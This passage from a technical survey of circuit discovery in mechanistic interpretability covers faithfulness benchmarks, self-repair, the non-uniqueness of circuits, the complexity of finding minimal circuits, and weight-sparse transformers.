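Velez and Clune required a CFN to be at least as fit as the original network. Researchers set more criteria for a circuit, which should be faithful to the full model, complete (including everything the model uses for the task) and minimal (including nothing else).

A simple test of completeness is to silence the circuit and check that the rest of the model fails. A stricter test is to knock out the same parts in the circuit and in the full model, then compare how much the performance of each drops. The CFN that ARK extracts from the backup pair at the summer output would fail the stricter test.

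Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, define faithfulness as

$$f=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one, $N$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. If $m$ is 4 for the full model, 3 for the circuit and −1 with every component replaced, then $f$ is 4/5, or 0.8.

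A larger circuit is usually more faithful, so the benchmark measures $f$ at ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the connections to all of them. If $k$ is the fraction kept, the two final scores are

$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk$$

A circuit that matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. If a circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer, $f$ can exceed 1. This raises CPR, much as Velez and Clune accept a CFN that is fitter than the original, but it counts as an error under CMD.

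Existing methods nearly solve the easy cases, as measured by CMD. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, several methods reach a CMD of 0.02 or 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. On difficult school science questions in Llama-3.1 8B, a much larger model, the best baseline scored 0.18, compared with 0.74 for random circuits.

CPR has risen a lot. In the competition described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), averaging four methods' rankings raised the CPR on the name task in GPT-2 Small to 2.43, from 1.85 for EAP-IG. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) added a correction for the curvature that EAP ignores and beat EAP and EAP-IG on both scores in five of six settings. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, then reached an average CPR of 5.6 on the benchmark's hidden test set, against 1.95 for the runner-up.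 They train a mask like those in the previous section, but draw a new circuit size at every step, so one run ranks all the components.

A CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the right answer several times as strongly as the model does, not that they imitate it well. Arora and colleagues trained the mask to maximise this effect. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured the released circuits that consist of whole components. Their results imply an average CMD of about 0.92, compared with 0.24 for circuits from their own method. The circuits with the highest CPR may therefore be a bad choice for someone who wants to know how the model does the task.

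Neither score puts much weight on minimality. Half of each integral is taken over circuits with more than half of the connections, and Arora and colleagues calculate that a random ranking gets about 0.25 of CPR in that range. Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead average over the logarithm of circuit size, which gives small circuits more weight.

The result also depends on which connections researchers keep. Many keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that this can raise accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected connections.

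Faithfulness tests whether a circuit is sufficient, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues add two scores based on removing the circuit. "Kill" is how much performance on the task drops, and "net" is kill minus the average drop on other tasks. Velez and Clune made the same comparison with two tasks in their season knockouts. On the model Qwen3-1.7B, one version of EAP-IG matched the best methods on kill in four of five tasks, but its net score was negative in three, apparently because it had found heads that many tasks need.

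### When later parts make up the loss

Knockout scores are harder to interpret in language models because later components often compensate for the damage, an effect called self-repair. In GPT-2 Small, three heads known as name movers copy the right name to the output. When researchers knocked them out, other heads that had been mostly inactive took over some of the copying.

One can measure self-repair by comparing how much a head adds directly to the score of the right token with how much that score falls when the head is silenced. If the head adds 1.0 but silencing it lowers the score by only 0.3, later components have made up 0.7. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this for every head in the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B, on a million tokens of its training text. To avoid measuring noise, the study averaged over the 2 percent of tokens where each head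 had its largest direct effect. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but a small but noticeable loss remained.

Much of the repair comes from weaker suppression rather than from a spare copy. *Copy Suppression* (2023) traced 39 percent of the self-repair on the name task to two heads that normally lower the score of names the model is about to repeat. Without the name movers, these heads have less to suppress, so they lower the right name's score less. Some of the remaining repair comes from backup heads that work in a different way.

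Self-repair can reverse the ranking of components by importance. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements, silencing the name movers lowered the score difference by 0.14, while silencing their backups lowered it by 0.74, which made the backups appear more important. When they also held later components at their values from the undamaged run, the effect was 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

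ACDC tests a connection by its effect on the final output, so it may drop a connection if later components compensate for its loss. ARK's test of a node is less prone to this problem because it doesn't depend on how later components respond. ARK can therefore detect changes that ACDC misses, while only ACDC can show whether a change affects the final output.

Correcting for these interactions has so far helped less than the example of the name movers suggests. Vaidyanathan and colleagues built a search that silences large sets of heads together and gradually shrinks the sets. With one setting per model, its average kill score over 15 combinations of model and task was 0.65, against 0.64 for knocking out each head alone and ranking the results. With settings chosen for each task, its net score was better, at 0.54 against 0.47. Holding later heads fixed during the search lowered all three of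 its scores on two of the three models. The clearest practical gain was speed on the largest model, where the search took about 15 minutes instead of 97.

### Many circuits that pass the same test

Even without self-repair, a search can mislead if many other circuits would have passed. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted these circuits in networks small enough to check every possibility.

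Méloux and colleagues studied a network that computed "exclusive or", with two inputs, two hidden layers of three nodes and one output. They ran every possible circuit in it as a separate network, without the other nodes and connections, and 85 circuits got every answer right. For each of these, they looked for ways to read every node as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that fitted its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

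Working in the other direction gave a similar result. They started from two algorithms for "exclusive or" and looked for places in the network where changing a node had the same effect as changing a step of the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As they widened the hidden layers from two nodes to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

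These numbers overstate how many meaningfully different circuits there are, because adding an idle connection to a working circuit gives another working circuit, and both are counted. Preferring the smallest circuit would remove many of these duplicates, but Méloux and colleagues found that more than one circuit still remained.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows why with the "A or B" circuit, where A alone and B alone are equally small answers. A stronger test can distinguish them from the full circuit. If we set the input to 0 and force B to 1, the real network outputs 1, but a circuit that contains only A still outputs 0. Only the circuit with both nodes responds correctly to every such intervention, so the answer is now unique. But it is larger than the smallest sufficient circuit, so a researcher has to choose between a minimal set and one that includes all the backups.

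Chen and colleagues looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 by training one mask after another, with a penalty for reusing connections. Two circuits for the name task, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both scored 100 percent. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1 percent of the connections in either circuit. Only 11 connections appeared in all of 20 runs, each of which had high accuracy.

They conclude that several different mechanisms are active in the intact model. Their evidence that several circuits are sufficient is strong, but it doesn't establish that the intact model uses them all. With the first circuit removed, the rest of the model still contained 93 percent of the second circuit's connections, yet its accuracy was 46 percent, no better than guessing between two names. Either the 7 percent that the two circuits share are crucial, or the second circuit works only when other parts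 of the model are removed.

Their smallest circuit raises the same doubt. Its three connections run from the input through the first MLP block and one late head to the output, and it gets 86.7 percent of the names right. The head is one of the two that *Copy Suppression* found lowering the scores of repeated names. With only this route left, the head has no information about which words to attend to, so it probably attends to all of them about equally. It would then suppress "John", which appears twice, more than "Mary", which appears once. This shortcut gives the right answer, but the intact model quite possibly finds it another way.

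Circuits vary partly because the searches require too little of them. Chen and colleagues found circuits with another mask method. When the circuits only had to choose the right name, the least similar pair overlapped by 6 percent, but the lowest overlap rose to 34 percent when they had to match the model's probabilities for all tokens. Noise is another cause. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that circuits changed considerably when the same search used a new sample of data, and that the random variation in EAP's estimates often exceeded the effect they were meant to measure. More data could reduce this kind of disagreement, but it would not break ties between exact backups.

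Two circuits with different connections may also do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a sequence-copying task, using tokens from four frequency bands and a mixed control. The circuits differed, but connections found with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. A core shared by most bands kept at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. To check that the tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules that used different components, and the tests told the rules apart.

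*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found the opposite, that circuits which differed because of reasonable choices in the analysis were not functionally interchangeable. Both results can be right because the studies varied different things. Different connections alone are not good evidence that two circuits use different mechanisms, nor is an equal score good evidence that they use the same one.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) is the most direct test in larger models so far. In pre-trained models from three families, it tested every subset of each group of neurons that appeared to control a model's answer. Alternative subsets were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Non-uniqueness therefore also occurs outside toy networks, but its extent seems to vary from question to question.

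### How hard it is to find the smallest circuit

An exhaustive search would reveal the ties, but for GPT-2 Small it would have to examine about $10^{9633}$ sets of connections. A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the difficulty. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025) that many searches of this kind, including the search for the smallest sufficient circuit, are intractable in general, and that efficient methods can't even guarantee a good approximation. The best possible score is therefore unknown, so *MIB* and similar benchmarks compare methods with each other.

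Weaker kinds of minimality are easier to reach, and Hadad and colleagues distinguish several. Their six-node parity circuit, which outputs $x_2$, illustrates the differences:

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| quasi-minimal | removing some known part breaks the circuit | all six nodes |
| locally minimal | removing any single part breaks it | nodes 1 to 5 |
| subset-minimal | no smaller set inside it works | nodes 2 and 4 |
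| cardinally minimal | no smaller set anywhere works | node 1 |

Finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes very few tests. The connections can be listed in any order and removed from the top. The full model performs the task and the empty one doesn't, so at some point removing one more connection breaks the task. A binary search, which tests the midpoint and repeatedly halves the range, finds such a point among 32,000 connections in about 15 tests. The connections left just before that removal form the circuit, but thousands of them may be idle.

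ACDC takes much more computation and usually returns a far smaller circuit, but one pass doesn't guarantee even local minimality. A connection that was necessary when ACDC tested it can become unnecessary after later removals. Repeating the pass until nothing changes would fix that, but it would still miss groups of connections that can only be removed together, such as those of nodes 2 to 5 in the parity circuit.

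### Training with few connections

The search would be easier if the model had fewer connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained such models on Python code at OpenAI. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the model and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

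They then looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they trained a mask over individual nodes, froze the masked nodes at their average activation, and kept the smallest circuit that reached a set level of error. Circuits in the sparse models had about a sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Silencing a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

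The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head carries the result to the end of the string. These parts have only 41 connections to the rest of the model. With numbers this small, even ARK's approach of testing every set at each node might be feasible.

Gao and colleagues used another circuit to predict a failure. The model determines whether to close one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. A longer text should dilute that average, so they expected the model to make mistakes on long lists. The complete model did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This successful prediction is better evidence than a high faithfulness score, because the search had not used those inputs and the test did not depend on deleting anything.

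*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined individual weights and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models each have an understandable role, which was not true of an ordinary model.

In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes its predictions worse. Making the model larger improves both its predictions and its circuits, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They call sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and do not expect them to match the most capable models. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with a translation between the two at each layer, so that the sparse model could help explain the ordinary one. These results are preliminary.
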